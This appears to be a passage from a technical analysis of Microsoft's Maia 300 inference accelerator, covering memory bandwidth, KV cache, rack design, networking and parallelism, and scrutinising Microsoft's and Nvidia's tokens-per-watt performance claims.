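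Decode for a single user needs very few. A byte holds two 4-bit weights, at two operations each, so the chip performs four operations per byte. Maia 200 could have performed 1,440 and Maia 300 could have performed 770. Both are almost entirely limited by memory, and the time per token is simply the time to read the weights. For the 70-billion-weight model, reading 35 gigabytes takes 5 milliseconds on Maia 200 and 1.9 on Maia 300. That caps one user's speed at about 200 tokens a second on the older chip and 510 on the newer one. (The scaling factors would add about 6% to the data, and speculative decoding could raise both caps.)

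With batching, each additional conversation adds four operations per byte of weights, but the chip doesn't have to read the weights again. Arithmetic becomes the limit at a batch of about 360 conversations (1,440 ÷ 4) on Maia 200 and about 190 (770 ÷ 4) on Maia 300. The batch sizes are the same for 8-bit weights, because the number of weights per byte and the peak arithmetic rate both halve. If an operator stores weights in 4 bits but calculates at the 8-bit rate to preserve precision, both batch sizes halve.

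The calculation so far leaves out the KV cache, which makes the memory look excessive. On that basis, with 360 conversations, Maia 200 would produce about 72,000 tokens a second and Maia 300 about 99,000, a gain of 36%, and most of the new bandwidth would go unused.

### What the KV cache does to the balance

Suppose the model's cache takes up 164 kilobytes per token, as in the earlier hypothetical example. Each conversation has its own cache, so a bigger batch increases both the reading and the arithmetic. In a typical model of this size, eight attention heads share each stored key and value, so the chip performs 16 operations per byte of cache, however many conversations it handles. Either chip could perform far more in the time it takes to read a byte.

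For each conversation of 1,000 tokens in the batch, Maia 200 needs 0.014 milliseconds to apply the weights to the new token and 0.023 milliseconds to read the cache. Each added conversation therefore adds more memory time than arithmetic time, so arithmetic never becomes the limit, however large the batch. On Maia 300 the two times are nearly equal, at 0.010 and 0.009 milliseconds. Memory limits speed at every batch size once conversations exceed about 600 tokens on Maia 200, or 1,100 on Maia 300. Maia 300 therefore still has more computing power than decode can use for any conversation longer than a page or two.

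| Work on one chip | Maia 200 | Maia 300 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, 1 user, cache ignored | 200 tokens/s | 510 tokens/s | 2.6 times |
| Decode, 360 users, cache ignored | 72,000 tokens/s | 99,000 tokens/s | 1.4 times |
| Decode, 100 users with 10,000 tokens each | 3,500 tokens/s | 9,100 tokens/s | 2.6 times |

In the last case the caches take up 164 gigabytes, nearly five times as much as the weights. Each user gets about 35 tokens a second from Maia 200 and 90 from Maia 300.

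Response times are another reason to favour bandwidth over capacity. Microsoft's paper cites 20 to 30 milliseconds per token as an example of what its services must achieve. A chip whose memory is full of weights and caches has to read nearly all of it for each round of tokens. That takes Maia 200 about 31 milliseconds, just over the limit, so it would have to leave some of its memory unused. Maia 300 could read its full 288 gigabytes in 16 milliseconds. If Microsoft had added capacity without bandwidth, much of the new memory would have been too slow to use for live conversations.

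These figures are theoretical peaks, and Maia 200 has not come close to its peak memory bandwidth. In Microsoft's matrix tests, it reached up to 99.7% of peak arithmetic with 16-bit numbers when arithmetic was the bottleneck. When memory was the bottleneck, it reached only 51% of peak bandwidth with 16-bit numbers and 56% with 8-bit ones, which Microsoft attributes to the smaller matrices in those tests. At half its peak bandwidth, Maia 300 would need 32 milliseconds to read its full memory and would also miss the time limit. High bandwidth is also harder to use fully. If data takes half a microsecond to arrive, the chip must have 9 megabytes in transit at all times to sustain 18 TB/s, compared with 3.5 megabytes for Maia 200 at its own peak.

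Mixture-of-experts models make memory even more important relative to computing power. If each token goes to one expert in sixteen, a batch of 190 conversations gives each expert only about 12 tokens. A dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, balances the chip's memory and computing power with 190 conversations, but the mixture-of-experts model would need around 3,000. Microsoft's paper says the company optimised Maia 200 mainly for models with around a trillion weights and expects mixture-of-experts designs to shape future workloads.

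Other techniques reduce the demand on memory. Storing the cache in 4 bits doubles the context length at which memory becomes the bottleneck, to about 2,200 tokens on Maia 300, and some newer models compress their keys and values much further. Speculative decoding lets one reading of the weights and the cache serve several tokens. If these methods spread faster than conversations lengthen, a chip with more computing power would have been the better choice. Microsoft has bet that contexts will grow faster. Chiappetta reports that Microsoft designed Maia 300 for reasoning over long contexts and for agents that need quick responses, both of which depend heavily on decode.

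### The work that gains little

Of Maia 300's own tasks, processing long prompts benefits least, because arithmetic limits the speed of prefill and the extra bandwidth goes unused. On the 70-billion-weight model, a prompt of 100,000 tokens needs about 14 million billion operations for the weights and another 13 million billion for attention, where the number of operations grows with the square of the prompt's length. With the weights in FP4 and attention in FP8, that takes at least 4.0 seconds on one Maia 200 and 2.9 on one Maia 300. If arithmetic had improved as much as bandwidth did, the minimum would be 1.5 seconds. This matters for agents and document analysis, where a user may wait for the model to process a very long input before it produces a short answer. Microsoft can compensate by assigning more chips to prefill, since it sizes the groups for prefill and decode separately, but the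 additional chips use more power.

Short requests in very large batches, such as sorting millions of brief messages into categories, gain only about 36% for the same reason. So do diffusion models, which generate images and video by refining the whole picture over many steps and do a lot of arithmetic each time they read their weights. Microsoft's paper lists diffusion models among those that will need still more computing power.

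This design suits training least. Training processes huge batches of tokens together, and each token needs about three times the arithmetic of inference because the system must also calculate how to adjust every weight. Training also relies on 16-bit numbers, which Maia 200 multiplies at only an eighth of its FP4 rate. If Maia 300 keeps that ratio, it would reach about 1.7 petaflops at 16 bits, and training would leave most of the chip's 18 TB/s of memory bandwidth unused.

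## How do thousands of the chips work as one system?

A model with a trillion 4-bit weights takes up 500 gigabytes, more than one Maia 300 can hold, and a popular service has to run many copies of its model at once. Microsoft therefore mounts the chips in trays, mounts the trays in racks, and links up to 128 racks into what it calls a superpod.

### Tray, rack and superpod

Each tray holds four chips and a host processor, an ordinary CPU that receives requests and loads programs onto the chips. The tray also has its own memory, storage and cooling. Peddie notes that this design eliminates separate host trays, and ServerNews adds that the change frees rack space and lets Microsoft manage power and cooling as one system.

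The totals for each level follow from the figures for one chip and one rack:

| | Chips | HBM | Memory bandwidth | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tray | 4 | 1.15 TB | 72 TB/s | |
| Rack (24 trays) | 96 | 27.6 TB | 1,728 TB/s | 167 kW |
| Superpod (128 racks) | 12,288 | 3,539 TB | 221,000 TB/s | 21.4 MW |

A superpod's 21 megawatts is roughly what 18,000 American homes use on average. If the site uses a fifth of its power for cooling and other overheads, it needs a grid connection of almost 27 megawatts for each superpod.

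At 950 watts each, the 96 accelerators in a rack draw 91 kilowatts, or 55% of the rack's maximum power. The other 76 kilowatts has to cover host processors, switches, ordinary memory, power conversion losses and probably some safety margin.

### Cooling

Liquid removes more than 80% of a rack's heat, or at least 134 kilowatts at full power. It cools the accelerators, their voltage regulators and the switch chips, while air cools the memory modules and drives. Removing that much heat takes about 3 litres of water per second, warming by 10°C as it flows through the rack. Air removes the remaining heat, up to 33 kilowatts, which is more than most racks of ordinary servers produce in total.

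Operators can connect a rack to the building's water system or, in an air-cooled data centre, add a heat-exchanger unit. Hot liquid flows through radiators in the unit, and fans blow room air across them. The building's air conditioning must then remove all 167 kilowatts of the rack's heat, so an older site may have to space the racks out. Microsoft's paper on Maia 200 describes a similar option for that chip and explains that most data centres do not yet have liquid cooling.

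### How data travels between chips

Each Maia 300 has 32 network links of 400 gigabits a second, according to ServerNews. Together they carry 1.6 terabytes a second in each direction, only 14% more than on Maia 200. Memory bandwidth grew much faster, so a Maia 300 can read its own memory about 11 times as fast as it can send data to other chips, compared with five times on Maia 200.

Each chip is linked directly to one other chip in its tray, so the two can exchange data without a switch. Data for any other chip in the rack travels over electrical connections through one of six switch chips, which sit in three liquid-cooled trays. Data for another rack then continues through a second tier of optical switches. Copper can carry signals at these speeds for only a few metres, so longer connections use optical fibre.

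Microsoft says each Maia 300 has up to 750 GB/s of bandwidth between racks, a little under half the chip's total if both figures refer to one direction. A Maia 200 can send at most 400 GB/s through switches. Each switch in a Maia 200 rack has 96 ports for chips and 32 for other racks, so if all the chips send data to other racks at once, each gets about 133 GB/s.

Microsoft also changed how the chips in a tray connect. On Maia 200, 20 of each chip's 28 links run directly to the three other chips in its tray. Dighe and Levin defended that design in January 2026, arguing that sending local traffic through switches adds delay, power use and cabling. On Maia 300, each chip connects directly to only one neighbour, so more local traffic goes through switches, with those drawbacks. Microsoft probably made the change for flexibility, since direct links favour groups of four, while a switched rack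 lets software combine 8, 16 or 32 chips as a model requires.

### Why one network needs no separate network card

Like the earlier Maia chips, Maia 300 uses a single Ethernet network for traffic within and between racks. Deutscher explains that when a system uses one network within racks and another between them, moving traffic from one to the other usually requires the host server's CPU or a separate network card.

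Maia's built-in controller puts all data into Ethernet packets, whatever the destination. A switch reads each packet's address and sends it either to a chip in the same rack or up to the second tier. Nothing has to translate between two protocols, so the card is unnecessary. Software also uses the same commands for every transfer in the superpod, and a chip can start a transfer without involving its host. This helps speed because the PCIe 6.0 connection between host and chip carries about 128 GB/s in each direction, less than a tenth of the network links' capacity.

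A shared network can also divide its bandwidth between traffic within a rack and traffic between racks to suit the workload. Deutscher reports that Maia 300's network can adjust this split. With two separate networks, spare capacity on one cannot relieve congestion on the other.

The main disadvantage is that Microsoft can't upgrade the network without a new chip. NAND Research raised this point about Maia 200, and the new generation is an example, since its links still run at 400 gigabits a second. A company that uses separate network cards can replace them when faster ones come out.

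### Tensor parallelism: several chips share a layer

Tensor parallelism splits every table of weights among several chips. Suppose a layer multiplies the list (1, 2) by a table whose rows are (3, 5) and (4, 6). The answer is (11, 17), because 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11 and 1 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 17. One chip can store the first column and compute the 11 while another stores the second column and computes the 17. Each chip reads only half the table, which takes half as long, but the two must then combine their results.

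A typical layer needs two such exchanges, so a model with 80 layers needs 160 for every token. Microsoft's paper estimates that a small message takes up to about 4 microseconds through the switched part of Maia 200's network. If Maia 300 is similar, the exchanges add about 0.64 milliseconds to each token. For one user of the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier examples, this soon outweighs the time saved on reading:

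| Chips sharing the model | Reading weights | Exchanging results | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.94 ms | none | 510 |
| 4 | 0.49 ms | 0.64 ms | 890 |
| 8 | 0.24 ms | 0.64 ms | 1,130 |
| 32 | 0.06 ms | 0.64 ms | 1,430 |

Eight chips are only 2.2 times as fast as one, and 32 are only about a quarter faster than eight. Messages between racks would also have to pass through the second tier of switches, adding delay 160 times per token. Peddie reports that Microsoft therefore keeps tensor parallelism inside a rack.

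Microsoft's communication library chooses how the chips exchange data based on the amount. For small amounts, each chip sends its piece directly to all the others in one step. For large amounts, the chips form a ring and pass pieces along it. This takes seven steps with eight chips, but it uses the bandwidth better because every chip sends and receives the whole time. In a test on eight Maia 200 chips in two trays, Microsoft reached 94% of the network's theoretical bandwidth for large transfers and 78% of the limit set by latency for small ones.

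### Expert and pipeline parallelism: dividing a model between racks

Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. Each expert's weights stay on its chip, and the chips exchange only short lists of numbers for each token. In a layer with four experts on four chips, for example, the routing step might assign a token to experts 2 and 4. The chip handling the token sends the token's list to chips 2 and 4, which apply their experts' weights and return the results for the original chip to combine.

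This arrangement also gives each expert a larger batch. In the earlier example, a batch of 190 conversations gave each expert only about 12 tokens. If sixteen groups of chips, each with a batch that size, share one set of experts, every expert receives about 190 tokens. Microsoft can spread experts over several racks to create these larger pools.

But the traffic is harder to plan because it depends on what users write. If many tokens need the same expert, other chips have to wait for the one that holds it. The exchange also resembles the all-to-all traffic that Maia 200's network handled at only about half speed.

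Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layers. One rack might run layers 1 to 40 and another layers 41 to 80. Each token then crosses between the racks only once on its way through the model, and a short message goes back to start the next token. These transfers are infrequent enough that a delay of a few microseconds hardly matters.

Splitting a model across two racks makes room for a larger model but does not speed up a single user's answer. The second rack cannot start on a token until the first has finished with it, and the first cannot start on the next token until the second has produced the current one. With a single batch of conversations, each rack would be idle half the time. Operators avoid this by running at least two batches, so that the first rack processes one while the second processes another.

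An operator can combine all these methods. For example, groups of eight chips within a rack might share each layer, with the layers divided between two racks.

### Following a request through prefill and decode

If a user asks the 70-billion-weight model to summarize a 100,000-token document, prefill takes at least 2.9 seconds on one Maia 300. If that chip were also generating answers for other users, their text would freeze during that time. Software can limit the problem by cutting the prompt into pieces and processing them between decode steps, but prefill and decode still compete for the same chip.

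Microsoft instead assigns prefill and decode to separate workers, each made up of one or more chips. The KV cache has to move from the first worker to the second, and it uses the same Ethernet network as everything else. The messaging scheme in Microsoft's Maia 200 paper shows how such a transfer can work:

1. The prefill worker processes the prompt and builds the KV cache in its own memory.
2. The decode worker reserves space for the cache and sends the address of that space to the prefill worker.
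3. The prefill worker's network controller writes the cache directly into the reserved space. The packets can take different routes and arrive in any order, and both controllers record which ones have arrived.
4. When the transfer is complete, a semaphore signals that the data is ready, and the decode worker starts writing the answer.

If a packet is lost, the controller can read its data again from the original memory, so it doesn't need its own copy. The prefill worker can also send one layer's keys and values while it computes the next layer's.

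For this document, the cache takes up 16.4 gigabytes. At 750 GB/s, it would reach another rack in 22 milliseconds, less than 1% of the time prefill took. Smaller models need smaller caches. In its paper, Microsoft calculates that Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, needs a cache of about 940 megabytes for 16,384 tokens, which would take little more than a millisecond to send.

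Separate prefill and decode workers also let Microsoft adjust the chips to each task. On Maia 200, it can save power on decode chips by lowering the clock speed of their arithmetic circuits while keeping memory at full speed, whereas prefill chips run both fast.

### How two services would divide the same rack

Peddie writes that a service for long documents would give more hardware to prefill and a chat service more to decode. A rough estimate of the difference for the 70-billion-weight model assumes that the document service receives 100,000-token prompts and writes 500-token summaries, while the chat service receives 1,000-token prompts and writes 4,000-token responses, most of which is intermediate reasoning.

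The model fits on one chip, so each chip can work independently. A decode chip has room for the weights plus the caches of about 15 documents or 500 chats. In either case, it takes 15.6 milliseconds to read everything once and write one token for each user. The decode time per request is that time divided by the number of users and multiplied by the number of tokens in the answer.

| | Document service | Chat service |
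|---|---|---|
| Prefill time per request | 2.9 s | 0.010 s |
| Decode time per request | 0.52 s | 0.125 s |
| Chips for prefill | 81 | 7 |
| Chips for decode | 15 | 89 |
| Requests per second for the rack | 28 | 680 |

These figures assume peak speeds, so a real rack would handle fewer requests and might need a somewhat different split. But the two services need such different splits that no fixed one would suit both. With 48 chips in each group, the document service would handle about 40% fewer requests and the chat service about 45% fewer. Because all the chips are identical, Microsoft can change the split in software as demand shifts and doesn't have to choose one when it orders the racks.

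The document service might also group its prefill chips. Microsoft's paper gives 0.3 to 4 seconds as an example of how long a service may take to produce the first token. Eight chips working together could reduce the 2.9 seconds to around 0.4, with little increase in total chip time.

### Spare chips in other racks

In a system this large, some hardware is always failing. Even if each chip lasted ten years on average, a superpod would lose more than three chips a day. With tensor parallelism, one failed chip can stop its whole group. If eight chips share a model and one fails, the other seven are missing an eighth of every table and cannot finish a layer.

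Microsoft's remedy is to keep hot spares, chips that are already switched on and ready for work. Peddie reports that scheduling software can use spares in another rack of the superpod without changes to the kernels, the small programs that perform operations such as matrix multiplication. The kernels don't need to change because they use the same commands to reach a chip in any rack. Microsoft can therefore share a pool of spares among many racks instead of keeping some in each.

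If a chip in another rack replaced one member of a tensor-parallel group, the group's frequent exchanges would have to travel between racks, so it would usually make more sense to move the whole group to spare chips. The spares can copy the weights from another group that runs the same model, but prefill workers would have to rebuild any KV caches on the failed chip unless the system has stored copies.

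### Moving a model from GPUs to Maia

Much of the world's fast AI code uses CUDA, Nvidia's programming system for its own GPUs, so Maia needs different kernels. To make switching to Maia easier, Microsoft offers a development kit that starts from PyTorch, a widely used Python framework in which developers describe a model as a series of operations.

According to Dighe and Levin, developers using Maia 200 can take kernels for common operations from Microsoft's ready-made libraries, or write their own in Triton for unusual operations and compile them for Maia. If a kernel is too slow, they can rewrite it in Microsoft's low-level Nested Parallel Language (NPL).

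The kit also includes tools to convert weights to shorter formats, check the model's accuracy afterwards and find the slowest operations. A simulator lets engineers prepare models before they have chips, which would be useful in the months before Maia 300 is deployed.

Getting good speed is the hard part. ServeTheHome reports that kernels need tuning for the hardware, and a few poor ones can slow the whole model. If an operation that takes 5% of the time on a GPU runs ten times slower on Maia and everything else runs equally fast, the model takes 45% longer. New models often introduce new forms of attention, for which Microsoft may not have a tuned kernel yet. Maia 300 adds another complication, because kernels written for Maia 200's uniform memory don't account for which memory stacks are closest to each chiplet.

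In its paper, Microsoft responds that GPU programmers face much the same work. It points to FlashAttention, a widely used routine for computing attention, whose developers have published four papers adapting it to successive GPUs. It also notes that Nvidia redesigned its matrix instructions between its Hopper and Blackwell generations, which broke compatibility with older code. The comparison is fair for the most heavily tuned kernels. But far more people write and share code for Nvidia's GPUs, so their developers can often use someone else's solution, while much of the work for Maia falls to Microsoft.

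Microsoft at least controls most of the software, so its engineers can tune a model once and use it across all the racks that serve it. Peddie notes that Maia chips run models from OpenAI, Microsoft and open-source developers, and that the hardware can change without necessarily changing the model a customer sees. Someone using Copilot would not have to rewrite anything.

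## Do Microsoft's performance and efficiency figures hold up?

Microsoft made four performance claims in its announcement. Three are Microsoft's own projections for Maia 300, because no production system existed at launch. The fourth is about Maia 200, which already runs some of Microsoft's services.

| Claim | Chip | Basis | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 times the tokens per rack | Maia 300 | Projected | Maia 200 rack |
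| More than 2.5 times the performance per watt | Maia 300 | Projected | Maia 200 |
| 40% more tokens per megawatt | Maia 300 | Projected | "Leading GPU-based systems" |
| 1.7 times the tokens per watt | Maia 200 | Apparently measured | "Leading GPUs" |

Frontier's *Microsoft Maia 300 Shifts AI Competition to Integrated Inference* (2026) cites the trade publication TechTarget for the main complaint, that Microsoft did not disclose the models, response-time targets or measurement assumptions outsiders would need to repeat the comparisons. One of those assumptions, context length, can greatly change the result.

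The published hardware figures still allow some checks. The calculations assume peak speeds and use the same model as before, with 70 billion 4-bit weights (35 gigabytes) and 164 kilobytes of KV cache per token.

### Seven times the tokens per rack

A Maia 300 rack holds 96 chips, twice as many as a Maia 200 rack, so each chip has to produce about 3.5 times as many tokens for the rack to produce seven times as many. Peddie attributes much of that increase to memory. Each chip has roughly 2.5 times the memory bandwidth, so a rack has about 5.1 times as much in total, using unrounded figures. Microsoft needs a further gain of about 36% to reach seven times the tokens.

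Faster arithmetic barely speeds up decode, so the last 36% must come from something other than the 36% increase in peak arithmetic, even though multiplying the three ratios gives almost exactly seven.

Shorter number formats could supply the gain. If the new chip read 27% less data for each token, it would produce 36% more tokens from the same bandwidth. Storing about two-thirds of the data at 2.5 bits per number and the rest in MXFP4 would achieve that reduction. Microsoft would then be comparing two versions of a model, one more heavily compressed, and would need to show that the more compressed version's answers were as good.

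Better use of the existing bandwidth could also close the gap. Maia 200 reached only 51 to 56% of its peak in Microsoft's memory-limited tests, and a chip that reached 75% would need no change of format. Faster links between racks should also help mixture-of-experts models, whose traffic Maia 200's network handled poorly.

The gain may also require nothing extra, because it depends on how fast each user's answer has to arrive. Suppose every user has a 10,000-token conversation and must receive 75 tokens a second. The chip then has 13.3 milliseconds to read the weights and every user's cache once. Maia 200 can read 93 gigabytes in that time. The weights take up 35 gigabytes, leaving enough for the caches of 35 users. Maia 300 can read 240 gigabytes and serve 125 users. It has 2.6 times the bandwidth but serves 3.6 times as many users, because both chips must read the same 35 gigabytes of weights.

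| Work | Gain per chip | Gain per rack |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of long prompts | 1.4 times | 2.7 times |
| Decode with memory full | 2.7 times | 5.4 times |
| Decode at 75 tokens a second per user | 3.6 times | 7.1 times |

At 100 tokens a second, the gain per rack would be more than eightfold. Splitting the model over several chips weakens the effect because each chip then reads only part of the weights, but operators usually can't remove it entirely. A sevenfold gain is therefore believable for a fast chat service. A service that mostly reads long documents would gain less than half as much, which is consistent with Microsoft's "up to".

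### More than 2.5 times the performance per watt

If a Maia 300 rack produces seven times the tokens of a Maia 200 rack with 2.5 times the performance per watt, it must draw 2.8 times the power. The Maia 300 rack's limit is 167 kilowatts, so a Maia 200 rack would draw about 60. That figure is a minimum because Microsoft claims "more than 2.5 times" the performance per watt.

The chips' power ratings provide a rough cross-check. The 48 accelerators in a Maia 200 rack draw up to 36 kilowatts, and the 96 in a Maia 300 rack draw up to 91, or 2.5 times as much. If accelerators account for the same share of power in both racks, the older rack draws about 66 kilowatts and the newer one delivers nearly 2.8 times the performance per watt. The two claims are therefore consistent with each other and with the chips' ratings, which rules out an arithmetic error, but both could still be too high by the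 same amount.

The efficiency claim must refer to decode, because in prefill a Maia 300 rack would do 2.7 times the work for at least 2.5 times the power, an improvement of less than 10% in work per watt. In decode, bandwidth per watt only doubles, and the remaining quarter must again come from formats, software or a demanding response speed.

### 1.7 times the tokens per watt for Maia 200

The only claim about hardware in daily use concerns Maia 200. Times of Oman reports Nadella as saying that the chip "was delivering" up to 1.7 times more tokens per watt in Teams and Copilot, while the same article describes the Maia 300 figures as Microsoft's expectations. Chiappetta says the comparison is with "leading GPUs" and also lists Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office tasks, among the products.

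The size of the advantage Microsoft claims is plausible. Maia 200 has 9.3 GB/s of memory bandwidth per watt of chip power. A GPU in Nvidia's GB300 rack has 8 TB/s of bandwidth and a power limit of about 1,400 watts, or 5.7 GB/s per watt. Maia 200's ratio is 1.6 times as high, which is close to Microsoft's figure.

Still, production figures have a bias that laboratory tests avoid, because Microsoft decides which features to move to Maia and would sensibly begin with those that run well there. A gain of 1.7 times on these features doesn't mean that the rest of Copilot would gain as much. It also isn't clear whether Microsoft divided by the power of the chips, the racks or the whole data centre, or whether engineers had tuned the GPUs' software as carefully as Maia's.

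### 40% more tokens per megawatt than which GPUs?

Reuters, in The Express Tribune, says Microsoft did not name the systems it used for this comparison. Deutscher calls the 40% an estimate and thinks the phrase probably refers to Nvidia's products. If so, the two main candidates are the GB300 rack, from the Blackwell generation, and its successor, Vera Rubin NVL72. Each has 72 GPUs.

Microsoft says that Maia 200 is 1.7 times as efficient as leading GPUs, and that Maia 300 is 2.5 times as efficient as Maia 200. Together, these figures imply that Maia 300 is about 4.3 times as efficient as those GPUs, but Microsoft claims only 1.4 times. Different workloads could explain some of the difference, since all these figures are for favourable cases, but a factor of three is probably too large to explain that way alone. The simplest explanation is that Microsoft compared Maia 300 with a newer and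 much more efficient GPU.

The racks' specifications support the same conclusion. The GB300 power figure is well supported. Reuters gives 142 kilowatts per rack, and Doubleword's *What is a Megawatt Worth?* uses about 143 kilowatts of installed power. At that power, a megawatt would supply seven GB300 racks, compared with six Maia 300 racks.

| | Maia 300 rack | GB300 rack |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 96 | 72 |
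| Memory capacity | 27.6 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,728 TB/s | 576 TB/s |
| FP4 arithmetic | 1,325 petaflops | 1,080 petaflops |
| Rack power | 167 kW | 142 kW |
| Bandwidth per kilowatt | 10.3 TB/s | 4.1 TB/s |
| Arithmetic per kilowatt | 7.9 petaflops | 7.6 petaflops |

Per kilowatt, Maia 300 has about 2.5 times the bandwidth of GB300 but only 4% more arithmetic. Its advantage in tokens per megawatt would therefore range from almost nothing in prefill to 2.5 times in decode, and more at high response speeds. A 40% gain falls within that range and would fit a service that spends a little over half of its GB300 power on prefill. But Microsoft designed the chip for decode, and could easily have found a workload for its launch post that showed a much larger gain over GB300.

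Vera Rubin is a harder comparison for Maia 300. Deutscher writes that Maia 300 has the same 288 gigabytes of memory as a Rubin GPU and about 20% less bandwidth. Nvidia specifies 22 TB/s per GPU, or 1,584 TB/s for the rack, so the two racks have almost equal bandwidth and the comparison depends on power. Operators can adjust the power limits on GPUs and racks, so there is no single figure to use, and the table works backwards from possible values.

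| Power of a Vera Rubin rack | Bandwidth per kilowatt | Maia 300's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 142 kW (as for GB300) | 11.2 TB/s | −7% |
| 153 kW | 10.3 TB/s | none |
| 190 kW | 8.3 TB/s | 24% |
| 214 kW | 7.4 TB/s | 40% |
| 230 kW | 6.9 TB/s | 50% |

For bandwidth alone to account for Microsoft's 40% figure, a Vera Rubin rack would have to draw about 214 kilowatts, roughly 50% more than a GB300 rack. That is plausible, since it has nearly three times the bandwidth and more than three times the FP4 throughput.

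Vera Rubin therefore looks like the better fit, though this is an inference from public specifications and Microsoft has not confirmed it. Maia 300's 2027 service date also supports the inference. If it is right, the 40% applies only to work that is almost all decode. Nvidia advertises 50 petaflops of FP4 for each Rubin GPU, compared with 13.8 for Maia 300. A Rubin rack drawing 214 kilowatts would have about twice Maia's arithmetic throughput per kilowatt and would clearly outperform it on prefill.

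If Microsoft used GB300, the result is less impressive than it sounds, because GB300 will be the older product by the time Maia 300 arrives.

### Nvidia's 30 times, and why workload matters so much

Seven weeks before Microsoft's announcement, Nvidia published a much larger number for the same kind of measurement. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that Vera Rubin delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of GB300. Nvidia measured this on actual chips running DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model. The test replayed recorded sessions of AI agents writing software, including the growing context, calls to outside tools and launches of sub-agents. The recordings come from AgentX, a workload compiled by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, which had not yet reviewed the results when Nvidia posted them.

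The hardware improved far less than 30-fold. Bandwidth per GPU rose 2.75-fold and peak FP4 arithmetic about 3.3-fold, and the new rack probably uses more power. Most of the 30-fold gain must therefore come from the test conditions.

Response speed is probably one of them. The example below compares one chip of each kind at two settings, with every user having a 10,000-token conversation. In the relaxed setting, the operator fills the memory with users and sets no minimum speed. In the fast setting, every user must get 200 tokens a second.

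| Tokens per second from one chip | Relaxed | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 GPU | 4,300 | 600 |
| Maia 300 | 9,600 | 6,600 |
| Vera Rubin GPU | 11,800 | 9,000 |
| Vera Rubin compared with GB300 | 2.75 times | 15 times |
| Maia 300 compared with GB300 | 2.25 times | 11 times |

At 200 tokens a second, a chip has 5 milliseconds for each round. A GB300 GPU can read 40 gigabytes in that time, but the weights take up 35 of them, which leaves room for only three users. A Vera Rubin GPU can read 110 gigabytes and serve 45 users. The gap is this large because 200 tokens a second is close to the GB300's maximum speed, where its output collapses. Anyone can therefore get a large ratio by comparing the chips at a speed the older one can barely reach. Real racks spread the weights over many GPUs, so the collapse happens at higher speeds.

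Koparkar also explains why agents behave differently from chat. Chat and document summaries typically involve 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, but an agent's context can grow to hundreds of thousands, because the text from each step becomes part of the input for the next. When an agent returns from using a tool, the system can continue at once if it still has the KV cache, but it must repeat prefill if it has deleted the cache to make room. Repeating prefill for a 100,000-token context takes a Maia 300 at least 2.9 seconds, while fetching a saved copy of the cache from the host's memory would take about 0.13 seconds. Nvidia's software moves less active caches to host memory and storage, and sends each request to GPUs that already hold the relevant context. A benchmark of agents therefore partly measures how well the software manages its caches.

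The same post contains another "up to" figure, which puts GB300 at 15 times the efficiency of Nvidia's earlier Hopper generation on the same model. The two figures can't be multiplied to make Vera Rubin 450 times as efficient as Hopper unless both maximums occurred at the same response speed, and there is no reason to expect that.

Combining Nvidia's figure with Microsoft's creates the same problem. If Maia 300 produces 1.4 times as many tokens per megawatt as GB300, then Vera Rubin would be more than 20 times as efficient as Maia 300 on agentic coding. If Maia 300 is 1.4 times as efficient as Vera Rubin, it would be 42 times as efficient as GB300. Neither result is credible for racks with these specifications. The 40% and 30-times figures can both be accurate for their own workloads, but they are almost useless for comparing the two companies' systems.

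Nvidia's claim is nonetheless easier to check than Microsoft's. Nvidia identified both systems, the model and the workload, and an outside firm was due to review the claim. Microsoft itself described inference performance in January 2026 as an efficient frontier, a curve showing the trade-off between goals, rather than a single number. For each of its October claims, however, it gave one number without saying where on the curve that number lies.

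### Objections to counting tokens

InfoQ reported that practitioners had questioned the tokens-per-watt claim that led the announcement. The claim lacks test conditions, and the amount of useful work per token obviously varies.

A small model produces far more tokens per megawatt than a large one on the same rack, but its answers may be worse. Two reasoning models can also reach the same answer using 1,000 and 4,000 tokens. The second uses roughly four times the energy while scoring just as well in tokens per watt. If an operator compresses a model into fewer bits, it might produce 40% more tokens per megawatt while the share of tasks it completes correctly falls from 80% to 55%. With the same number of tokens per task, the site would then complete slightly fewer tasks correctly than before.

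Even the token count is ambiguous, because some operators include the tokens in the prompt and others count only those in the answer. In the earlier estimates for one Maia 300 rack, a document service and a chat service process similar totals, 2.8 million and 3.4 million tokens a second. But the document service produces only 14,000 answer tokens a second, while the chat service produces 2.7 million, almost 200 times as many.

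Microsoft's per-megawatt figure is also ambiguous because it could be based on reserved power or on power actually drawn. A data centre has to reserve enough power for each rack's maximum, even if the rack usually draws less. Koparkar writes that Nvidia's power-management software can use that slack to fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same power budget, a gain as large as the advantage Microsoft claims. Which company comes out ahead could therefore depend on which power measure Microsoft used and whether the GPU systems in its comparison ran such software.

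*Intelligence Per Watt* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research, proposes an alternative measure, task accuracy per unit of power, which gives a system no credit for producing more text unless the answers are right. The group developed it for models small enough to run on a laptop, but the definition would work equally well for a rack. However, the result depends on which tasks the tester chooses, and the measure still needs a separate limit on response time. Borkar told Reuters that Maia 300 delivers "more intelligence for every watt", which is close to what the Stanford group measures, but Microsoft's figure counts tokens.

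NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* is the clearest defence of the metric. It argues that power is the constraint an operator can't escape, so tokens from a fixed power budget determine revenue, and that performance per watt "can't be gamed". The point about power is sound, and it applies to Microsoft as much as to Nvidia's customers. The rest is true only when everyone has agreed on the model, its precision, the mix of prompts and the response speed, because tokens from different systems are then worth the same. That agreement would remove most of the objections to the metric, but a company that states none of these conditions can choose the ones that suit its own chip.

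### Maia and the public benchmarks

Public benchmarks are designed to standardize those conditions. MLPerf, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, sets the models, a minimum accuracy and, for tests that imitate live services, a maximum response time. Companies submit results, which their competitors can inspect before publication. InferenceX, from SemiAnalysis, runs open models on different companies' hardware and plots the whole curve of total output against the speed each user receives. AgentX is its workload for agents.

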